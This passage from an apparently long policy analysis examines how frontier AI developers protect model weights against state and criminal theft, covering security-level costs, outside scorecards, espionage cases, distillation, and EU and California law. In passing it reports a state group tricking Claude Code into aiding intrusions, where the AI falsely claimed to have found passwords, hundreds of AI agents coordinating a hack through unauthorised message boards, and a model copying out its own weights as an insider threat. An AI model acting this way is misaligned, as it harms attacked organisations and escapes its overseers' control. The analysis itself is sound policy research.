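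In a smaller example with invented numbers, a state tries to steal the weights of four developers that have the same capability. Each developer has a 50 per cent chance of losing its weights, or 5 per cent if it adopts strong security, and the attempts are independent. If none of the four adopts strong security, the chance that every theft fails is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 per cent, so the state has about a 94 per cent chance of getting the capability from at least one of them.

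| Developers with strong security | Chance that at least one theft succeeds | Chance that no theft succeeds | Average number of thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 6% | 2.0 |
| One | 88% | 12% | 1.55 |
| Two | 77% | 23% | 1.1 |
| Three | 57% | 43% | 0.65 |
| All four | 19% | 81% | 0.2 |

As in the earlier example with three developers, most of the benefit comes when the last developer improves. The first developer to improve lowers the state's chance of success by only six percentage points, while the fourth lowers it by 39. The premise is even stronger if the state can make only one attempt and picks the easiest target, because its chance of success then stays at 50 per cent until the fourth developer improves, when it falls to 5 per cent.

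But the first developer's effort still helps. Each improvement nearly doubles the chance that no theft succeeds, whatever order the developers go in, and the last one achieves so much only because the others came before it. Each improvement also reduces the average number of thefts by the same amount, which matters if more thefts mean more harm, for instance because each stolen copy could leak to criminals.

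The premise fails, as Google's similar argument does, if one developer has a clear lead. Suppose only one of the four has a model that can automate AI research. If it adopts strong security, the state's chance of stealing that capability falls from 50 per cent to 5 per cent, even if the other three do nothing. This protection lasts as long as the lead. If the others catch up nine months later with weak security, the state's chance rises to 88 per cent once it has tried to steal from all four. The leader's security will still have given defenders nine months to fix software flaws and governments nine months to negotiate.

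A developer often can't tell which of these situations it is in. Karnofsky himself writes that it is very hard for Anthropic to know its competitors' protections and, to a significant extent, even their capabilities, especially for models they use only internally. A company that assumes it is level with its rivals will underinvest in security if it is actually ahead.

Karnofsky also pointed out in 80,000 Hours' interview that the premise doesn't apply to sabotage. If a state has secretly sabotaged the models of seven out of ten companies, the world can still trust the other three companies' models, and customers have a reason to switch to them. Each company that protects itself therefore helps, whatever the others do. For this reason, he argued for shifting the emphasis from preventing theft towards preventing sabotage. But he also said many of the measures overlap, so a developer that protects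 its models from tampering also gets some protection against theft.

A company that adopts stronger security first may also make it easier to get the others to do the same. Karnofsky observes that regulators find it much easier to require something developers already do than something nobody has tried. If one developer showed that it could run its research at SL4, its competitors could no longer argue that this was impossible.

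Even where the premise holds, it mainly supports a rule that binds every developer. Nevo starts from nearly the same facts, arguing that a company that invests heavily in security on its own puts itself at a disadvantage, and concludes that the government has to step in. Karnofsky doubts that the companies could solve this by agreement, because he thinks some of them don't want to slow down at all and would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. But he also says that AI risk can't get really low without government policy.

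### Cost: how much strict security slows research

Karnofsky writes that the measures needed against the best-resourced states seem "incompatible in any near term with being a high-velocity AI development company". For example, the SL5 draft would let systems that hold the weights run only code that staff had already tested and cryptographically signed. The draft also bans interactive coding on those systems, but researchers often work that way, changing a few lines, running them and seeing what happens.

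RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that they expected to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. Some insisted the weights can't be secure unless a developer cuts the number of people with authorised access, for instance to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. They also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Some thought these limits would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they would severely harm it and achieve little. Anthropic has since introduced such a limit and continued to release models, which suggests that a developer can keep working under at least a moderate version.

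Good design can make strict security less disruptive to research. RAND thought developers could ease much of the conflict over access by giving researchers the restricted interfaces it recommends from SL3 upwards. The SL5 draft reserves its strictest rules for small "weight enclaves" inside a larger isolated network. Researchers, and AI models running experiments, could still try out code quickly in the larger network. Thiergart rejects the extreme compartmentalisation typical of US government programmes because of its "prohibitive productivity costs", and thinks it would be extremely hard to get engineers to move to a data centre in the desert. She wants the industry to adapt the government's methods where it can and otherwise invent new ones.

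The cost also depends on how a model is used. Isolation is very expensive for a model that serves millions of customers over the internet, and Thiergart considers it an open question whether a developer could serve a model at SL5 at all. But the draft standard is mainly for companies close to automating their own research, whose best models might earn them more by doing that research than by serving customers. A developer could keep such a model on an isolated network and sell a less capable one. This would make it less expensive to secure the model that a state would most want to steal.

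Nevo answers the cost premise with "optionality", which means developing the tools for SL5 now and deciding later whether to use them. Designing a secure chip or building a pilot data centre doesn't slow anyone's research. This answers the objection that strict security is premature, although somebody still has to pay for the tools. But the tools don't protect models until developers use them, and even the task force's six months is a long time if a model's abilities jump unexpectedly. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky was sceptical of option value in policy generally, because nobody can be sure that a government will use an option well.

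A developer can lose its lead to theft as well as to slower research. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer is twelve months ahead of a foreign rival and that a theft would wipe out its lead. Without strong security, it has a 50 per cent chance of a theft during the next year, so it can expect to keep six months of its lead on average. Strong security cuts that chance to 5 per cent but slows research by 20 per cent, which shrinks the lead to 9.6 months if nothing is stolen. The developer can then expect to keep about 9.1 months on average. On these numbers, strong security preserves more of the lead unless it slows research by more than about 47 per cent.

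This probably exaggerates the benefit, because a thief gets a model but not the people who made it, so might not catch up completely. The calculation also leaves out domestic competitors. The developer would fall 2.4 months behind any that didn't adopt the same security, and it may well care more about them than about a foreign state. Nevo also argues that if a foreign state plants a hidden flaw in a model to use in a future war, the developer's peacetime profits don't change, so a company that weighs only its own costs has little reason to prevent it.

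Karnofsky also argues that work on one kind of security takes effort away from others. He worries that Anthropic's focus on protecting weights led it to neglect many small, dull improvements that would help against a wide range of attacks. That is a reason to make those basic improvements first, and RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that good basic infrastructure makes more advanced measures work better.

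### "Cannot stop every operation" and "need not defend against any"

A developer almost certainly can't stop every state operation today. That doesn't mean it has no need to defend against states at all, and most of the five premises don't support that conclusion.

The feasibility premise supports only the claim that some operations will get through. A developer at SL4 would probably stop most standard operations, which are far more common than the handful of top-priority ones it would remain exposed to. The responsibility premise has the same limit, at least as Thiergart and RAND defend it, because the government help they think a company needs is for SL5.

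A defence that often fails can still be useful, because even rich states have limited resources. RAND cites leaked documents showing that US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011 across all their targets. A state might readily steal from an AI developer if the theft cost as much as one ordinary operation, but if it cost as much as five, the state would have to give up four more operations to do it. Thiergart was unsure that developers would reach SL5 in time, but she was certain that they could make attacks much more expensive.

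The cost premise can justify not adopting the strictest measures, but it can't justify doing nothing, because some defences against states, such as requiring a second person's approval, cost little or are worth having anyway. The collective-action premise comes closer to excusing a company entirely, but it applies only to theft, and only if the company's rivals are about as advanced and poorly protected. It doesn't justify every developer in the industry choosing not to defend against states.

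Only the premise that the added harm is small could justify having no defence against states. If a state gained nothing from copying a model or tampering with it, even a cheap defence against that state would be pointless. A developer would have to show this for each model, and it is least plausible for models that find zero-days or speed up AI research.

A developer could therefore accept the sound parts of the argument and still make a fairly demanding promise. It could commit to stopping standard state operations by a stated date, admit that it can't yet stop the top-priority ones, and start now on the buildings and chips needed to stop those. If Karnofsky is right about how long the work takes, and the developer doesn't want to pause, the date for stopping standard operations would have to be at least two years away.

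## How outside reviewers have judged the commitments

A developer that promised to stop standard state operations by a set date would still have to convince outsiders that it had kept the promise. Several groups now grade AI companies on safety, but they work mostly from what the companies publish. A reviewer can tell from a policy how clear and demanding a promise is, but not whether a thief would get past the defences.

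### Grades for the written promises

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk, has produced the most detailed scores for security promises. Its paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were based only on the frameworks, and companies got less credit for what they said they "may" do than for what they said they will do. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 51 per cent.

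The reviewers gave each framework two scores for security, one for how well it defines the protection a model needs and one for how well it describes the measures. The two scores can be far apart. Meta got 75 per cent for the definition, because it sets different limits on access for different levels of risk, but only 10 per cent for the measures. OpenAI got 10 per cent for the definition, the lowest of the 12 frameworks, because it doesn't specify how much security is enough, and 40 per cent for the measures. Amazon, with nearly three pages of detail on topics such as encryption standards, had the highest score for measures, 74 per cent. xAI claimed that it could stop any motivated non-state attacker, but got zero because it gave no details of how.

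When Stelling and colleagues scored companies on defining the protection they need, they checked whether frameworks contained commitments, not whether the companies could keep them. G42 scored highest, at 90 per cent, partly for promising that even state-sponsored organisations would be "highly unlikely" to get the weights of its second-tier models. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI contributed to the process of writing G42's framework. Amazon scored highest on proof that the measures are strong enough, at 50 per cent, for using mathematical methods to verify some of its controls. Only Anthropic and OpenAI referred to any outside check that their security was sufficient, and each scored 25 per cent.

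These scores are already somewhat out of date, because they cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy instead of version 3.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is more recent and much broader. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public documents and a survey that five of them answered. Seven experts graded the companies in six areas, weighing the evidence as they saw fit. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

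None of the 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* is specifically about the security of weights. The institute says it can't assess what companies invest in protecting weights because they rarely disclose it. The nearest grade is for safety frameworks as a whole, which cover much besides security, and it doesn't track security promises closely. Anthropic's grade rose from C+ in the December 2025 edition to B- the following July, although in between Anthropic had dropped its promise to meet the ASL-4 standard or pause. Google DeepMind's fell from C+ to C over the same period, although Google had raised its recommended security for misuse from SL2 to 2+. The panel may have had good reasons for both changes, but someone who used the grades to compare protection against theft would be misled.

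AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, is the only one of these assessments with a category for defence against the strongest attackers. It scores companies on whether they are preparing to protect their weights and code from top-priority state operations (SL5) by the time AI greatly speeds up AI research. In July 2025 Google DeepMind scored 5 per cent, Anthropic 3 per cent, and OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek zero. Stein-Perlman describes the scores as largely judgement calls and says he endorses "the words more than the numbers", so the gap between 3 and 5 per cent means little. The very low scores for every company are more informative, but they measure only preparation for SL5, so a company with excellent defences against criminals could still get zero.

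| Company | Future of Life Institute, overall, July 2026 | Same index, safety frameworks, December 2025 and July 2026 | Stelling and colleagues, overall | AI Lab Watch, extreme security, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+, then B- | 34% | 3% |
| OpenAI | C | C+, then C+ | 33% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+, then C | 20% | 5% |
| Meta | D+ | D+, then C- | 21% | 0% |
| Microsoft | Not graded | Not graded | 18% | 0% |
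| xAI | F | D+, then D | 16% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | F | F, then F | No framework | 0% |

METR compared the same 12 frameworks in December 2025 without scoring them. It put the companies' own words on security side by side, which is a better guide than any of the grades to which attackers each company names. But readers still have to decide which wording is stronger, and the companies use different terms.

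The commitments are also hard for reviewers to judge because nobody has settled how much security a given model needs. According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), one limitation of current frameworks is the lack of clear methods for defining acceptable risk, linking it to capabilities and choosing protections.

### Estimates of the actual defences

In April 2025, AI Lab Watch argued that nobody could work out OpenAI's security level from a list of principles such as multifactor authentication and "least privilege" (giving people only the access they need). It asked instead for evidence about results, such as a statement that competent testers had tried a particular attack and failed. A company could publish that without describing the defence.

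Four months later Stein-Perlman made his own estimates anyway. By then Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their best models might help extremists make biological weapons, so each had to argue that extremists couldn't steal them. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* compares their claims with RAND's levels:

| Developer | What it claimed by August 2025 | AI Lab Watch's judgement |
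|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Protection against most attackers, including organised cybercrime, but not against insiders with access to the weights | Adequate if true, but the exclusion is "dubious" |
| Google DeepMind | SL2 | Credible, but too low for its models |
| OpenAI | Risks "sufficiently minimized", with no attackers named | Probably slightly above SL2 |
| xAI | Protection against a motivated non-state attacker | "Very implausible" |

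These judgements rest on little evidence. Stein-Perlman had no inside access and called the figure for OpenAI a guess. He doubted xAI because it had shown nothing about its security and even Google didn't claim to be that secure. He also mentioned a report that xAI had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations, but a company could make that mistake and still protect its model weights well.

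His criticism of Anthropic is stronger, because many outside attackers can hack an employee, so a company that is vulnerable to many of its insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders. Anthropic's 2025 standard covered a criminal gang that used a researcher's stolen password, but it didn't cover the researcher. Controls that wouldn't stop the researcher might not stop a gang that had taken over the researcher's laptop and account. Requiring a second person's approval helps in both cases, provided that person notices something is wrong.

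The estimates are also more than a year old. Since then Google has raised its recommended level, OpenAI has announced tighter controls for Astra, and Anthropic has tested isolated environments. All three companies may now be above their 2025 levels, although attackers also have better tools.

There is little disagreement that AI developers are vulnerable to state attackers. None of the 2025 estimates comes near SL4, and Anthropic has said that no developer can stop the most capable attackers. In December the Financial Times reported on security reviews that, according to Faisal's summary, warned that OpenAI and Anthropic were "highly vulnerable" to state hackers. Anthropic's admission is the strongest evidence, because the company knows its own defences and had a commercial reason not to make it, though it can't know its rivals' defences nearly as well.

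A reviewer with inside access could assess the commitments much better than these reviews did. METR has examined Anthropic's internal data to judge how much AI is speeding up the company's research. A similar review of security could report which class of attacker the defences had withstood in tests, without revealing details that would help a thief.

### Attacks on AI developers

In early 2023 someone stole internal messages from OpenAI. AI Lab Watch notes that the public learned of the theft only later and that OpenAI has declined to share security incidents in the past. Many more people at a company can normally reach its internal messages than its model weights. But an outsider still got into a leading developer's systems, and the messages may have contained the kind of research insights that RAND now treats as worth protecting in their own right.

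The best-documented insider case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a US jury convicted of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. While working at the company, he used his legitimate access to copy confidential files about its AI chips and data centres to a personal account. He also had ties to technology companies in China.

Ding's case shows that an insider at a frontier developer was willing to steal AI secrets and could do so for months. It is weaker evidence that an insider could steal weights, because documents are tiny by comparison. A limit on outgoing data that would hold up a terabyte of weights for days would let thousands of pages through in seconds. Ding is also hard to classify as either a state or a criminal attacker. The economic espionage charge required prosecutors to show that he meant to benefit a foreign government, but not that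 an intelligence agency had recruited him.

Neither case involved a state stealing a frontier model's weights. The exclusions in company policies would look more reasonable if no state had ever done so, but the lack of public reports is weak evidence of that, because thefts are hard to detect and companies don't have to announce them all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30 per cent chance that a state has already stolen a frontier model, and a 10 per cent chance that the public would have heard about such a theft. Hearing nothing then lowers the estimate only to about 28 per cent. If the public's chance of hearing were 90 per cent, the estimate would fall to about 4 per cent. The strength of this evidence therefore depends on how well developers can detect spies, which outsiders can't assess.

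### AI that makes weaker attackers stronger

Most promises that name attackers cover criminals, so they become harder to keep if AI gives criminals abilities that only states used to have.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in only at a few decision points. The AI also made mistakes, such as claiming to have found passwords that didn't work.

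If those percentages are right, ten people could run an operation that would otherwise take 50 to 100, which would bring an OC3 team close to OC4 size. But the share of the work that AI does is a poor measure of what a group can achieve, because the people may still do the hardest parts. The attackers in this case also had government backing, so the campaign doesn't show that a criminal gang could have done the same.

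The campaign also illustrates why a state might want the weights. The group had to trick Claude into helping, and Anthropic could watch what the group did and close its accounts.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026, is stronger evidence that small groups could become more dangerous. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos found thousands of zero-days across virtually every major operating system and browser. It also wrote working exploits without human guidance, and the cheapest runs cost under $50. An OC2 attacker, to whom RAND assigns a budget of $10,000, could afford 200 runs at $50 each. Most runs might find nothing useful, and the cheapest runs are not typical, so a usable exploit probably costs much more than $50. It could still cost far less than the $500,000 RAND cited for a tool to attack Chrome.

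Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but was less sure how much Mythos helped in practice with finding them. A gang attempting theft still needs skilled people to tell it where to look if finding flaws remains hard, but may no longer need them if exploiting flaws was the only hard part.

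In 2024, RAND's experts gave an OC2 attacker a 20–40 per cent chance of finding and using a zero-day, which now looks too low for anyone with access to a model like Mythos. Such an attacker might still be unable to steal the weights, because one flaw gets an intruder through only one layer of defence, and even RAND's SL3 requires two independent layers. A developer can also use its model to search its own systems for flaws before anyone else has access to the model, which few other targets can do.

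The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests that the number of people an attacker has may matter less than it used to. *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, an announcement by the American science policy group FAS, says in passing that hundreds of isolated OpenAI agents coordinated the hack through message boards that nobody had authorised. If this remark is accurate, software supplied the large, coordinated team that RAND assumes an attacker in its higher classes must recruit and pay.

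The US government has already treated access to these models as a matter of national security. In June 2026, within days of Anthropic releasing Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with more safeguards, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it under an export-control directive, according to the Future of Life Institute. That order is hard to reconcile with security promises that leave out foreign intelligence services. If the government worries about what foreigners could do with Fable 5, it has more reason to worry about the theft of a version without those added safeguards.

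### Copying a model through its public interface

A rival can train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, without breaking in. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which could easily pass for ordinary use.

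Security promises mostly ignore attempts to reproduce a model's abilities from its outputs, because these don't involve stealing the weights. xAI is an exception. In a part of its framework quoted by METR, on protecting its models, xAI says it has measures against large-scale copying of "reasoning traces", the written-out steps a model takes towards an answer. It describes these traces as highly effective for reproducing advanced abilities quickly, with far less computing power than the original model required.

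Distillation proves that well-resourced organisations want what frontier models can do and will break a developer's rules to get it, but not that they can steal weights. Opening fake accounts takes much less skill than getting into a guarded data centre, and a company willing to open them may not be willing to risk a break-in.

Distillation makes weight security somewhat less important for abilities that a developer offers to everyone, because a state that can copy most of them by querying the model has less reason to steal the weights. But a rival can distil only what the model will reveal. OpenAI's normal safeguards block most of Astra's hacking ability, for example, so someone copying the model through an ordinary account would capture little of it. Outsiders can't query a model that a company uses only internally, so they can't distil it at all. Distillation therefore can't reach the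 dangerous and unreleased abilities, which a state would have most reason to steal.

Success against distillation could therefore increase the risk of theft, a problem that Anthropic has acknowledged.

### Whether the coverage matches the threat

The argument that current coverage is adequate is strongest for the danger most of these promises were written to address, a novice using a model to make a biological weapon. States that want such weapons can hire scientists, and most novices can't break into an AI company. AI Lab Watch, a critic of the companies, thought in August 2025 that SL3 was appropriate for the models of the time. It wrote that full assurance would require SL5, but that even a developer focused on safety shouldn't be the only one to adopt it, partly because less careful companies would rush ahead. It also considered misuse of hosted models a relatively small problem, since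 a safeguarded model adds only the danger that open-weight, poorly guarded and stolen models don't already pose.

A defender of the companies can add that none of the attacks described here ended with a government stealing a frontier model's weights, and that AI helps developers fix their own software. A company with good security can also get a low grade, because SaferAI marks companies down for disclosing little, and a careful security team may have good reasons for doing so.

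The first objection to the commitments is that extremists could get a model that someone else has stolen. AI Lab Watch says the companies avoid discussing this possibility.

Even the case for SL3 depends on developers having reached it, which was doubtful at best for all four in 2025. They may have promised about the right coverage for the models of the time without actually providing it.

The most serious objection is that the models have changed. In 2025 the four companies worried mainly about biology, where a state gains little from theft. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI built models that can break into well-defended systems, and Anthropic declared that AI had sharply accelerated its own research. A state could use both abilities immediately. AI Lab Watch argued that if others can steal such a model at once, its developer can't slow down for safety without the risk of being overtaken, and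 that preventing the theft would take SL5. This argument is debatable when several developers are equally advanced and a state can steal from any of them. But SL3 isn't designed to stop the attackers who would gain most from these models, however well a company implements it.

The case for current coverage is therefore reasonable for a model whose main danger is helping amateurs, if the company really is at about SL3, but much weaker for the best models of late 2026. AI Lab Watch suggested that a company that finds SL5 too costly should have substantially better security than its rivals, prepare to demonstrate it, say openly that the race has left security in a bad state, and try to get other developers to improve together. Anthropic's admission about the most capable attackers is a step towards that openness. A demonstration would be the most useful of these steps to outside reviewers, because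 they could then grade a company on the attacks its defences had survived.

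## Attackers in the laws of the EU, California, New York and Illinois

Governments, unlike outside reviewers, can force a developer to reveal its defences and penalise it for failing to protect a model. The European Union and California already have laws that cover the security of frontier models, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. None of the four explicitly requires a developer to stop state attackers. The EU comes closest, because a developer that signs its code of practice must name the attackers it defends against. California's legislature passed a stronger rule in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

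### The EU's duty of "adequate" security

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act gives developers of the most advanced models four duties. CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, summarises them as testing the models, reducing their risks, reporting serious incidents, and ensuring cyber and physical security. The Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" but doesn't specify which attackers developers must defend against. Article 55 applies to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations), as was the case for GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Developers based outside the EU have the same duties if they offer such models in the EU.

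The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* of July 2025 sets out one way to meet these duties. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission drafted it, with Samwald, Bengio and colleagues writing the safety chapter. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that its security is adequate. Signing makes compliance easier to show, but the code states that even keeping to it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

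### Two groups every signatory must defend against

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* calls a signatory's list of attackers its "Security Goal". Under the chapter's glossary, the list must include at least non-state outsiders, insiders and other "expected" attackers.

The glossary also defines "non-state external threats" as operations by non-state attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the target. These attackers have major hacking infrastructure of their own but no existing access to the developer. The definition almost exactly matches RAND's description of an outside OC3 attacker, with euros in place of dollars. Because the mandatory definition limits attackers' capacity as well as their identity, it excludes a criminal gang that spends €5 million, although a developer might still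 have to include the gang as an "expected" attacker.

The definition of insiders is broader. It covers hostile operations by people or AI systems with access to sensitive resources, and its examples include senior managers, senior researchers, disgruntled employees and industrial spies who have infiltrated the company. It also covers accidental leaks and a model that copies out its own weights. The definition sets no limit on an insider's skill or budget and makes no exception for insiders who work for a government. An engineer recruited by a foreign intelligence service is still an insider under the code, so every signatory has to plan for at least one common kind of state operation.

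The EU code's requirement on insiders conflicts with Anthropic's ASL-3 standard of 2025, which excluded state-compromised insiders and anyone who could request access to systems that process weights from the attackers it covered. The second group would often include senior researchers, whom the code names, so Anthropic can't simply reuse the standard's list of attackers as its Security Goal. Anthropic may have given the EU a broader goal in a confidential document, in which case its legal commitment on insiders is stronger than its best-known public one.

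### When a state becomes an "expected" attacker

A signatory also has to plan for state hackers who break in from outside if they are "expected", a word the code doesn't define. The developer must take into account at least the current and expected capabilities of its models. It is therefore much easier to expect a state to steal a model that finds zero-days or automates research than one that mainly helps novices with biology.

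Google acknowledges in its framework that a model past its cyberattack threshold might interest well-resourced states, and Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for models that automate research. Either company would therefore find it hard to tell a regulator that it did not expect states to want such a model.

The goal must list the attackers a developer expects, so the natural reading is that the developer can't omit one merely because it can't yet stop that attacker. The code separately requires security to keep the risks from theft "acceptable", and a developer may continue developing or using a model only if the model's systemic risks are acceptable.

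But the developer writes the criteria for what is acceptable. It could argue that a state would gain little from the theft, or that the state could steal an equally good model elsewhere. The Commission can challenge that argument, but the code sets no fixed level of security for it to cite.

### The controls behind the goal

An appendix pairs each security objective with at least one control. For example, a developer has to account for every stored copy of its unreleased weights, and the listed control is a secure register of all the devices and locations that hold one. Other controls include:

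- alerts when someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage;
- decrypting weights only for legitimate use, and only into memory that doesn't keep them afterwards;
- limits on how fast information can leave the software interfaces that use the weights;
- background checks on employees and contractors who might get access to the weights;
- regular inspections of data centres for unauthorised people or devices;
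- "periodic personnel integrity testing", which could mean checking whether an employee reports a staged bribe.

A developer can phase in these controls as a model becomes more capable. This makes sense early in training, but the developer has to predict when the model will become worth stealing.

The rules on outside testing are looser. Signatories need independent security reviews only if their own expertise is inadequate, and then only "as appropriate". A large developer with a good security team could argue that it never needs an independent review. The code calls for frequent attack exercises, but a company's own staff can run them.

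The strongest part of the arrangement is the report that a signatory must submit to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, before releasing a model. The report must set out the Security Goal, every security measure, and how the measures meet the goal, including how far they follow guidance such as RAND's. The AI Office receives it without redactions, unless national security law requires them. A US developer might therefore have to leave out details that its own government had classified.

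The public sees much less, because signatories publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Signatories can also remove anything that would weaken their security or reveal sensitive commercial information. CSET criticised this limited disclosure for reducing outside scrutiny.

### How the SL3 minimum left the text

An earlier version of the code used RAND's scale directly. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) would have committed signatories to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent" and to defend against "well-resourced and motivated non-state-level adversaries", including insiders. They would also have had to achieve higher goals, such as SL4 or SL5, as specified in the detailed measures. METR also used SL3 as the minimum in an example of a framework a developer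 might write.

Four months later, the commitment no longer referred to SL3. The final text mentions RAND's report only as an example of guidance that a developer can compare itself with.

The drafters didn't explain this change in the statement they published with the final code. They wrote more generally of "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". Industry had been pushing for looser rules since the second draft, which separated security from other safety measures. A lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, called the draft's requirements for protecting stored weights "overly prescriptive". It asked for measures based on risk and outcomes, and more reliance on existing technical standards.

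That paper fits the direction of the change but doesn't prove that lobbying caused it. A later submission in the same register, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, asked the drafters to merge the security commitment with others but did not object to SL3. The first paper had requested something closer to a minimum defined by its goal than to a list of controls.

The last stage of drafting was also less open than the earlier rounds. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, members of the European Parliament complained that the Parliament was not consulted on significant changes, while most providers had reportedly received the full final draft. A technology industry association said the safety and security measures had been streamlined but still found the code too prescriptive.

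There are also good reasons, unrelated to lobbying, to drop the name. RAND wrote that its levels were not a compliance regime, and a European rule that cited them would depend on a document that RAND, an American research organisation, could revise. The drafters may have moved RAND's description of the attacker into the glossary to keep the substance of the minimum without relying on RAND's document.

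The final code kept most of the draft's security requirements. The draft required signatories to implement measures "designed to thwart" the attackers and to meet the SL3 goal, whereas the final code has them choose measures "appropriate" to a goal they write themselves. The draft also pointed towards SL4 and SL5. Under the final code, whether a developer must defend against stronger attackers depends on which attackers it expects. The draft protected weights and unreleased "associated assets", such as training code and algorithmic insights. The final commitment covers models and their physical infrastructure, so it is much less clear whether it protects a valuable research technique.

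### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. Its powers since 2 August 2026 include requesting information, accessing models and recalling them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

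To judge a Security Goal, the AI Office needs people who understand both intelligence operations and AI data centres. The code's drafters urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff and to recruit more like the UK's AI Security Institute, which pays unusually well for a government body. They had assumed the safety chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that with the threshold at 10^25 operations, the rules could cover hundreds of models within a few years. Unless the Commission raises the threshold, its specialists could spend much of their time on models that no state would try to steal.

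### California's vetoed bill named advanced persistent threats

California's SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Whatever their own policies promised, developers would have needed "reasonable" administrative, technical and physical protections against theft, other unauthorised access and misuse. These protections would have had to be appropriate to the model's risks, including those from "advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors".

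Under the bill, a developer that had decided in advance to ignore attacks by governments would have found it hard to show reasonable care. It wouldn't have had to defeat every intelligence service, since a reasonable defence can fail. Developers would also have needed yearly outside audits and had to report any theft of the weights to the Attorney General within 72 hours. For a first violation that led to harm such as injury, property damage or theft, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training.

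Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly to its singling out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them, rather than to the strictness of its security rule. Even so, when Senator Scott Wiener proposed a successor to his vetoed bill, he left out the reference to advanced persistent threats. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes the successor as a law about publishing safety protocols.

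### SB 53 enforces the developer's own description

The successor, the California Legislature's *SB 53*, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must write, implement and publish a "frontier AI framework". The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists ten things the framework must describe, including how the developer secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

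SB 1047 would have required developers to provide reasonable protection, whereas SB 53 requires them to describe their protection and then follow that description. The legislature acknowledged this choice in the findings attached to *California SB 53*, declaring that it intended to create more transparency and that collective safety would depend in part on developers themselves.

A developer can therefore comply with a framework that leaves out state attackers, provided that it does what the framework describes. It also has a legal reason to be vague. If a framework promises that a second person will approve every copy of the weights, one unapproved copy is a violation, but it may not be if the framework promises only "appropriate access controls". Similarly, a company that names the attackers it will stop takes on more legal risk than one that names none. A ban on materially false or misleading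 statements about catastrophic risk limits how far a company can exaggerate its defences, but it doesn't require more detail.

Checking is harder because developers can black out parts of the framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes. The framework must also describe how the developer uses outsiders to assess its protections, but SB 53 doesn't require an independent audit. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, and only the Attorney General can sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Under the vetoed SB 1047, the maximum would have risen with the cost of training. For a model at that bill's $100 million cost threshold, it would have been about ten times as high as SB 53's if nearly all of that went on computing power.

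Some critics think the law relies too much on disclosure. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that agencies should be able to set standards based on the best industry practice and hold companies to them. A developer could then no longer meet the law's security requirements just by describing weak defences honestly.

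### Anthropic's separate framework for California

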